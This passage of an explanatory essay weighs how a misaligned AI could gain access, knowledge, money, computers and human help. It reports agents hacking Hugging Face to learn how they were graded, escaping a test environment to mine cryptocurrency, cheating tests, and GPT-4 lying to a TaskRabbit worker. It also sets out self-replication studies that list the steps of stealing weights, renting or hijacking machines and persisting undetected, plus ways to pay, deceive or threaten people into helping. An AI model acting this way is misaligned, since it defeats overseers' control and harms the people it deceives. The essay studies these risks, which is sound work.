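They think requiring human approval for every action usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to the worriers' own account of why access spreads. They instead propose less burdensome controls: audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when something crosses a limit, and "least privilege", the security rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving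 its own design. For example, a bank could still refuse to open an account for a more capable AI.

### Do the figures bear them out?

For the economy, they mostly do. The 2025 essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If that survey is comparable with Stanford's, use has since grown by about half. According to McKinsey, the share of large firms scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Unger and Narayanan write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to combining people with AI after disappointing attempts at full automation. They favour this approach and don't say how many businesses have taken it.

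Hours and profits are poor measures of access, however. Suppose an accountant connects an agent to the firm's mailbox and uses it for ten minutes a week. That use would barely show up in a productivity study, but the agent can read every message, and the connection stays open between uses. Access can therefore become widespread well before the economic benefits do, and a misaligned system would need only the access.

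Software is the clearest exception to slow adoption. Anthropic says that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so the share took little more than a year to pass 80%. Such a change is easiest at an AI company, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the speed of adoption to differ between sectors. But other sectors also run on software, so they can come to depend on AI's work without deciding to adopt AI. Common Dreams raises a concern about AI models handling upgrades to systems that few people still understand. A hospital might reject an AI diagnosis tool and still depend on records software that agents rewrote last month.

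Their forecast for high-stakes work is harder to judge, since none of the adoption figures separates high-stakes uses, such as a hospital's treatment decisions, from routine ones, such as writing its newsletter. They also exclude military AI from the essay because, they say, much of it is classified and works differently. This limit is reasonable for an essay on economics, but it leaves out the field where access could do the most damage.

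Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of their view. In September 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It responds to a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. The article says known methods of control would have prevented this, but admits that Narayanan and Kapoor had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

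That admission weakens the framework more than it may seem to, because the framework relies on decisions about deployment. A year earlier, the authors had written that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the Hugging Face agents did damage before any customer could refuse them. AI as Normal Technology still treats these events as evidence of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The authors say that whether companies act on the warning is a test of their framework.

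They also allow that the pattern could break. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any single laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work, a view Hanson would have shared in 2008.

### What AI systems lack in law

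An AI system cannot vote, and in US law it cannot own property or make a contract in its own name. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with things like animals and rivers. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also bar AI from serving as a company officer. These laws are meant to prevent AI systems from being given rights, as some writers propose.

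Lacking legal standing does little to stop AI systems from doing business. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The contract binds whoever uses the programs, so if a company's AI agent orders two toner cartridges, the company owes the money.

An AI's owner may also be legally responsible for what it says. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. Rulings like this give firms a reason to limit what their systems may promise.

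Company law may offer a way around AI's lack of legal personhood. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and hold a bank account. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that someone could use a limited liability company, a common type of small firm, to give software nearly the same powers. The founder would set up the company as its only member, write an agreement that the company must do whatever the software decides, and then leave the company. A law against recognising AI as a person might not apply, because the state would never have done so.

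Other lawyers doubt that this would work. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and lawyers disagree about whether the founder's agreement could override that rule. A judge might also refuse to read a statute about human businesses in this way. US banks generally want the name of a person who controls a company before they open its account. But the company only needs to be memberless if no human is willing to stay. A founder who remains as the sole member and signs whatever the software proposes can keep the company and its bank account.

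## What could an AI learn from humanity's records, and what not?

AI systems already have more access to information than to resources or cooperation. An agent may need a company and a person's signature to hold a bank account, but it has learned from a large part of humanity's published writing before it starts work.

### Reading and looking things up

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers collect web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and a program splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the real token more likely. The finished model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because training on many passages made that answer more likely. The model doesn't contain a copy of its training text. It retains rare facts poorly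 and may produce a plausible falsehood instead.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on 550 billion tokens each. At roughly three words to every four tokens, a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 3,100 years to read that much.

Training stops at some date, so a model's weights contain nothing later. A search tool can provide newer information. The model writes a query, and software fetches pages and adds them to the text the model is working from. This doesn't change the weights, so the model loses the pages afterwards unless it saves notes.

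### Kinds of knowledge

Much of what people know is not in public text.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from making computer chips | How an AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Textbooks on how a transistor works | Training and search |
| Private but digital | A manufacturer's machine settings and fault reports | Someone connects it to the files, or it breaks in |
| Tacit (learned by practice) | A technician's feel for when a machine needs adjusting | Partly from videos and sensor data; otherwise by practising with a robot or getting the technician's help |
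| Embodied in machines and organisations | The production line, and the suppliers and routines that keep it running | It can buy the chips without learning how to rebuild the factory |
| Not yet known to anyone | Whether a new material will last ten years in use | Experiment |

Knowledge can move from one row to another. For example, when a technician films a repair and posts it online, some of her tacit skill becomes public.

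The table leaves out conclusions that follow from published facts but nobody has drawn yet. People disagree widely about how many of these a very fast and clever mind could find.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case that an AI could learn a great deal from humanity's records. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming either brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which seem to form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years.

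With ten years to study each picture, physicists work out that the first shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and after the second they propose laws for how the objects move. They make major revisions after the third, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, they conclude that their universe is a simulation and that the senders are slow and not very bright. They work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to connect them to the senders' internet, and then take over. Three days pass for the senders between the first conversation and the takeover, and half a billion years pass for the people in the simulation.

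An AI that thinks much faster than its makers would be in the position of those people. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what his observations implied. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But 4,194,304 bits could be enough to pick one possibility out of 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴, so this limit is far above anything human scientists achieve.

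The story's plot supports pure inference less than its moral does. Inference helps the people talk their way out, but after that they rely on others' records, equipment and cooperation. Once online, they read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders have already done. They steal money, send designs to the senders' laboratories and pay a stranger to mix the vials that arrive in the post.

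### Two theories and one video

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that no intelligence could get even Newton's theory of gravity from a few frames of an apple, let alone Einstein's. According to Newton, all masses attract one another. Suppose a webcam films two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

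where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is ten times too low, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.) Over ten seconds, with nothing else disturbing it, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, roughly the width of a dozen atoms.

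In a rival theory, everything near the ground accelerates downwards at the same rate and apples have no effect on each other, so they don't move sideways. If one pixel of the video covers a millimetre, this prediction differs from Newton's by less than a 700,000th of a pixel, so both theories predict the same video. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force between the apples. The rival theory is also simpler, because Newton's requires an enormous mass out of view, the Earth.

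A longer video would hardly help, because once the apple's acceleration is clear, new frames mostly repeat the same information. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with balls of about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out draughts.

Yudkowsky's claim can be read more modestly, as titotal acknowledges. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory, and a mind that is good at mathematics might well list it as a hypothesis. But an engineer has to know which theory is true, and the video can't settle that. An AI that has read an encyclopedia already knows, so the dispute matters for an AI with very little data and for questions that nobody has answered yet.

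### Answers that take too much computing

An AI could also know the laws of physics and still be unable to calculate with them. Physicists have known Schrödinger's equation, which describes how electrons behave, since 1926. A computer needs about K³ᴺ numbers to store the exact state of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With only ten points in each direction, storing their state would take about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

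Scientists use approximations instead and check them against measurements. A better mind might find better approximations, and sometimes the improvement is large. Many people thought predicting a protein's shape was hopeless until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it well without solving the exact equations. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. For a problem with no such archive, someone would first have to take the measurements.

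Some things are unpredictable even with unlimited computing power. Each time a pinball hits a round bumper, for example, any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper (Heninger, 2023). Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that there are limits on what any intelligence could predict.

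These limits may not protect anyone. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, accepts the limits but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, because a scheming AI can choose plans that don't depend on predicting chaotic systems far ahead. Sotala also finds real limits to prediction but still expects that AI could do substantially better than people.

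### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares now put the argument more cautiously than the 2008 story did. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. It compares them to a shopper who spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the total from three hours to 72 minutes, which makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast.

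But researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by noticing that old data already contain the answer, running many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or building a device that works whichever of their guesses is true. The website's example of old data being enough is Einstein's theory, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. A careful thinker therefore had good reason to accept the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919. titotal uses Mercury to make the opposite point, that the evidence came from centuries of precise work with telescopes. Both are right, and an AI with access to humanity's records would start with that work already done.

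The website's other main example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of schedule and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. This shows that better methods can greatly speed up research, but the project still took thirteen years, and the methods required building new equipment. Nobody has measured how far thought can replace experiments across science as a whole. It probably varies a lot between fields, since a software test may take seconds, while researchers studying ageing have to wait for their subjects to get old.

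### A test in the laboratory

By 2025, leading AI models outscored experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could help beginners do the work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants received only safety training and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

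The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that isn't known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to give a precise estimate of the effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI help greatly reducing success or making it more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with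 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Tacit skill explains part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a description. But the models also made errors unrelated to manual skill. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner couldn't tell. In the written tests, by contrast, experts phrase the questions in technical language. More than half of the people without AI also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, so some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up from public videos than people assume.

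The trial used models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. It also didn't test an AGI acting on its own aims. The beginners decided what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture. An AGI directing a willing helper would presumably ask for pictures constantly. But the helper might first have to find and equip a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

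### Leaving things out of the training data

If an AI gets much of its power from human records, developers could withhold some of them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen", and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second program to check whether they were about the dangerous subject.

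The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. On one type of test, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions about the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated tests. The effect also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Filtering text with a list of words takes little computing power, but it also removes harmless biology. The researchers admit that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. A model that can't discuss pathogens is also less useful to a doctor. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether a far more capable system could work out the missing facts from the remaining 90% of the text.

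A search tool restores much of the knowledge that filtering removes. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the models further. Filtering is most useful for a model with no search tool, or for facts that are hard to find online. A company that keeps its weights private could also put the missing texts in a separate database open only to trusted users.

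Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. The researchers suspect it works much less well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. This would make it hard to keep an AI from learning how to manipulate people. A developer can remove papers on a particular virus, but examples of deception and persuasion appear in novels, news reports and ordinary email.

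### A training world without people

A more drastic proposal is to train an AI inside a simulated world with no humans or human writing. The AI would learn to solve problems there without finding out that people exist, so it would have no reason to plot against them and wouldn't know how.

In *That Alien Message*, people living in a simulation work out that it has makers. The apple argument suggests that they couldn't learn much about the makers' physics that way. titotal illustrated it with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A simulated world needn't include the real laws of physics, and an AI can't discover a law that isn't there. It might still guess that someone designed the world, perhaps from shortcuts in the rules or from tasks that seem to have been set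 for it. But the people in the story begin to work out their makers' psychology only after the makers try to teach them a word. Developers who want to keep an AI ignorant of people would have to avoid trying to teach it even one word.

An AI trained in a simulated world, without human records, would lack nearly everything that makes current models useful. It would know no human language, medicine or law, and its developers would have to make the simulated world rich enough to teach it general reasoning without the text that models now learn from. They could study how it behaves towards other simulated creatures, which might reveal something about its aims. But to get a new drug from it, they would have to tell it about human bodies and diseases, and it would also learn something about the developers from each fact. If they gave it a search tool to save time, it could look up whatever they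 hadn't told it.

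## Could an AI get money and computers without permission?

An AI that had learned everything in humanity's records would still depend on a company that supplies its computers and can cut it off. It could stop depending on that company only if it had its own resources. Researchers call one way this might happen "rogue replication", in which a model's weights leave their owner's control and the copies get money and computers without permission, then use them to run more copies.

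Safety researchers have tested AI systems for this ability since at least 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents to study what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Their team later became METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They warned that once a system could gather resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, setting an upper limit on its other abilities might be much harder.

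### What a rogue copy would have to do

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government body published in 2025, divides rogue replication into four abilities:

- obtaining weights, which means copying them out of the place where the developer keeps them
- obtaining resources, either money or computers
- replicating, which means setting up a working copy on a new machine
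- persistence, which means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control

A system that lacks any one of these probably can't replicate. But the first requirement disappears if the developer publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates from outside data that freely available models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap holds, something similar to a new private model may be free to download in less than a year, even if the developer guards the weights.

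### Scores on the separate abilities

RepliBench contains 20 evaluations. In one, an agent has to open an account with a cloud company and pass simulated email and text message checks. In another, it has to set up a copy of a model that can then set up further copies. The institute ran everything on sealed-off computers and used imitations of banks and cloud companies where it could.

It tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This is a fair measure when an agent can keep trying, as with opening accounts. It is a poor measure of whether an agent could steal weights from a guarded server, where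 the first failure might alert security staff.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but bad at getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at an identity check that required a photograph and a matching fake document. Some failures had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused once they noticed they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. The scores may therefore understate what the same models could do with different training.

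Later models did much better. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute still considered real-world success unlikely, because its tasks were simplified and a model would have to complete several in a row undetected. If an attempt took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would succeed only about 13% of the time. The institute also had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

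### Tests of the whole sequence

In May 2026 the AI safety group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested the steps together. Three open-weight Qwen models each broke into a vulnerable server, installed its own weights and software there, and started a copy that attacked the next server. In one run, copies spread through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

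The group also tested Claude and GPT models. These can't read their own weights, so in successful attacks they installed a Qwen model instead of a copy of themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Palisade then ran a simulation using the measured speeds and success rates, which produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of suitable machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. Their test computers had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack, whereas a real rogue copy would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*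 reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

Anthropic looked at much cheaper hardware in October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether small models could spread across internet-connected television boxes and kitchen appliances. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.

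GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence and reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. But Anthropic had left the machines unlocked, and GLM-5.2 was too big to fit on them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 worked from another server and set up a much smaller Llama model on each machine. These smaller models were presumably far less able than GLM-5.2 to continue the attack.

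Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They think a self-spreading model could follow soon after, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, unless the model ran out of devices or their owners fixed them. There are plenty of insecure devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked machines, contained more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025.

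Such copies would think very slowly. Anthropic linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. At that speed, an agent would need three days to finish a job that took 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. Few homes have 15 such boxes, and linking boxes in different homes would probably slow the model further. A network like this could be a lasting nuisance, but it would be poorly suited to scientific research or running a company.

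Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, accuses Anthropic of building a case for restrictions on open-weight models, which compete with its own. Anthropic denies wanting a ban. It does have a commercial interest, but that gives more reason to doubt the forecast than the measurements, which other laboratories can repeat with the same cheap machines.

### What AI systems have earned in the open

An AI that didn't steal computers would have to pay for them. Project Vend, a shop that a Claude model ran in Anthropic's office, is one of the best-documented attempts to have an AI run a business. The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic reported that a customer during that phase offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

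The second phase went better. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive, and that AI approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

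People still did much of the work. The shopkeeper could not make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase, and staff again did the physical work. They also corrected its mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it once announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The profits were also partly due to customers growing tired of pressing for discounts.

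Truth Terminal, an AI-run account on the social network X, ended up with far more money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, told the BBC that Andreessen had first checked whether it was really autonomous, though Andreessen did not comment for BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). That October, an anonymous user created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, around one of the account's favourite themes. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, the total value of all the coins rose to about $300 million, and the account's wallet soon held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

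Truth Terminal contributed posts that people found funny. Andreessen gave it money, a stranger made the coin, and speculators drove up the price. CryptoNewz's *Goatseus Maximus* reports that other groups sent it their own coins in the hope of a mention, and that Ayrey approved each post before it appeared. Ayrey also managed the wallet, according to IQ.wiki. So an AI can attract money without doing useful work, but this case doesn't show that it can keep or spend the money by itself.

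Neither project took anything without permission, but a reported case from China comes closer. Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the cloud company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Mining turns computing power into money, so an agent with access to its developer's chips can earn money without customers.

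### What a million dollars a month would rent

Suppose rogue copies did earn a steady income. A month has about 730 hours, so at $2 an hour for one AI chip:

$2 × 730 = $1,460 per chip per month

$1,000,000 ÷ $1,460 ≈ 685 chips

A customer who wants newer chips, or can't sign a long contract, usually pays more. At $4 an hour, the same million dollars rents about 342 chips.

The number of copies depends on the size of the model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and cloud companies typically rent out machines with eight of these chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It needs two machines, or 16 chips, which leaves some memory for the model's computations. Developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, but one that took up 5,000 gigabytes would need about nine machines.

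| Size of the model | Chips per copy | Copies at $2 an hour | Copies at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes | 16 | 42 | 21 |
| 5,000 gigabytes | 72 | 9 | 4 |

These numbers are tiny compared with Karnofsky's 317 million. However, one installed copy can work on many tasks at once, just as a chatbot answers many users. If each copy could run 50 agents, 42 copies would run 2,100, about as many as a medium-sized company has employees but only 7% of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported running.

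The 1,000-gigabyte model would cost $23,360 a month to run at the lower price, or about $467 for each of its 50 agents. A competent freelance programmer earns much more than that, so the rent alone wouldn't rule out growth. The examples so far fall well short, though. One message from Project Vend's AI chief executive recorded $2,649 of revenue, before the cost of stock, towards a quarterly target of $15,000. Andreessen's gift would have paid to run two copies of the model for a month.

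### Banks, chips and competitors

Identity checks were the clearest obstacle in the 2025 tests. No model passed RepliBench's identity check, and the UK AI Security Institute concluded that models would have difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help. But it expected scores on the check to improve substantially, because better image generators came out after the test. Bank identity checks are also mainly a barrier to an AI with no human accomplice, since they don't stop it from using an account that a willing person has already opened. Nor do they stop an AI from using cryptocurrency.

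Size makes the largest models harder to steal and hide. O'Reilly argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would almost certainly attract attention. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 100 gigabytes takes at least 13 minutes to send, and a 5,000-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours. Size protects less where nobody watches the traffic, as in most homes. An open-weight model could also be downloaded from a public site that programmers use every day.

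Most chips that can run such models well are in data centres belonging to cloud companies and AI developers, so a few firms could watch for suspicious customers. They would struggle to spot a customer who rents two machines, since thousands of start-ups and university groups place orders of that size. An order for 685 chips is easier to notice, but an AI could split it between suppliers. The concentration of chips seems more likely to limit how far rogue copies could grow than to prevent a few from surviving.

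Competition may be a bigger problem for rogue copies. A rogue copy that sells programming has to compete with the developer's own copies of the same or a newer model, which customers can hire openly, with a contract and technical support. If many firms offer the same service, the price falls towards the cost of running the model, leaving little to pay for more copies. A rogue copy also has to put effort into hiding. It might do better at fraud, where honest firms don't compete. Anthropic's researchers mention a model that scams people for computing credits as one possible form of replication. But victims report fraud, which draws police attention.

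### Staying on the developer's computers

An AI could avoid the rent, the identity check and the long transfer by running extra copies on the computers it already uses. METR examined this possibility in a 2026 study of unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains why agents might do this even if they don't want freedom. Developers reward agents for convincing them that a problem is solved, and in METR's hardest tests agents routinely cheated to do so. More computing power could also help agents convince developers.

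METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could start a minimal deployment of this kind but would probably fail to keep it going under active investigation, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* Forty-two unauthorised agents would be about 0.14% of the 30,000 running at a company like Anthropic, so their share of the bill for electricity or chips might be hard to notice. But the company controls the accounts its agents run on, even where it rents the machines, so it can check what is running and stop it. An investigator looking for copies that had rented their own computers might need help from cloud companies in several countries.

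## Would people help it?

An AI that fails a bank's identity check could ask a person to open the account. Without capable robots, it would also need people for physical tasks, such as signing for a parcel or replacing a broken server. Researchers at RAND concluded that an AI would need people's help even to cause human extinction. But people could give that help without knowing what it was for.

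### Five kinds of helper

An AI could get help from people by paying, deceiving, persuading or threatening them. Others might help because they are committed to its cause. In each case, the AI must already have something to offer or use.

| Helper | What the AI needs first | Example | How the help could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Money and a way to send it | A courier collects a parcel | The courier keeps the money and does nothing, or asks who the customer is |
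| Deceived | Credibility: a believable identity and story | An accountant pays a false invoice | The accountant phones the real supplier |
| Persuaded | Good arguments and someone willing to listen | A scientist agrees to share unpublished results | The scientist thinks it over and backs out |
| Threatened | A damaging secret, or the means to do harm | An employee hands over a password to hide an affair | The employee confesses or goes to the police |
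| Committed | A following | An admirer rents servers for the AI | The admirer loses interest or boasts about it online |

Someone who takes a job with a fake company set up by an AI helps the AI because they are both paid and deceived. A leader who uses AI to seize power also helps it, but for the leader's own ends.

Criminals and spies already recruit people this way, often without meeting them. An AI that can only write and talk would be in much the same position, so their record is some guide to what it could do.

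### A small lie and a large one

The best-known case of an AI getting a person's help dates from early 2023, when the team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

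GPT-4 couldn't use a browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions on the website, and the test showed little about what the model could do alone. It showed more about the worker, who became suspicious within a few messages but accepted an excuse that was impossible to check. The favour was also tiny, and people with poor eyesight do need help with such puzzles.

People make larger mistakes when the deception is more convincing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected fraud when he received an email about a secret payment. But he then joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all faked by criminals, and transferred about $25 million. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, after the money had gone.

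### A marketplace for hiring people

In February 2026 a start-up opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connected to the site can search these profiles, post a task, choose an applicant and pay once the worker sends proof, such as a photograph. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick. The early tasks it described included holding up a sign about being paid by an AI, for $100.

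Workers signed up in large numbers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile published by the company's investor Y Combinator, founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users within two weeks. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no number of completed jobs. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde réel* cites a slightly higher count and also points out that the number of completed jobs is missing.

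Two studies of the listings suggest that few of these people have found work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. They had places for 12,049 workers, because one listing can have hundreds of places for people to follow the same Instagram account. Press reports of more than 11,000 job ads, such as Semafor's, probably counted places rather than listings. About 295 of the places had a worker, or roughly one for every 1,800 of the 539,000 registered workers the site claimed at the time.

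Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of them showed no worker, so "completed" may not mean that anyone did the work. Three months later, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks and found that requesters had cancelled 404 of them. Neither study had payment data, and each covers only one day, so the number of paid jobs is unknown.

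It is even harder to tell how many jobs came from agents acting alone. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software. An agent might have posted these on its own initiative or on a person's instructions, or a person might have written a simple program to post them. The site labelled all 99 as posted by humans. In YeckehZaare's later sample, 676 listings were labelled as human and 72 as agent or bot, and those 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names. Users or the site choose the labels, and outsiders can't verify them.

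Liteplo told the Spanish newspaper El País that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The article, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes the site's success as symbolic for now. *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (iProfesional, 2026), which relays more of El País's findings, describes four registered workers. No AI had ever hired any of them, and one had three dollars in their account.

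The individual stories also involve more people than they first seem to:

- In Budapest, someone stood in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." An artist had hired them, for $70.
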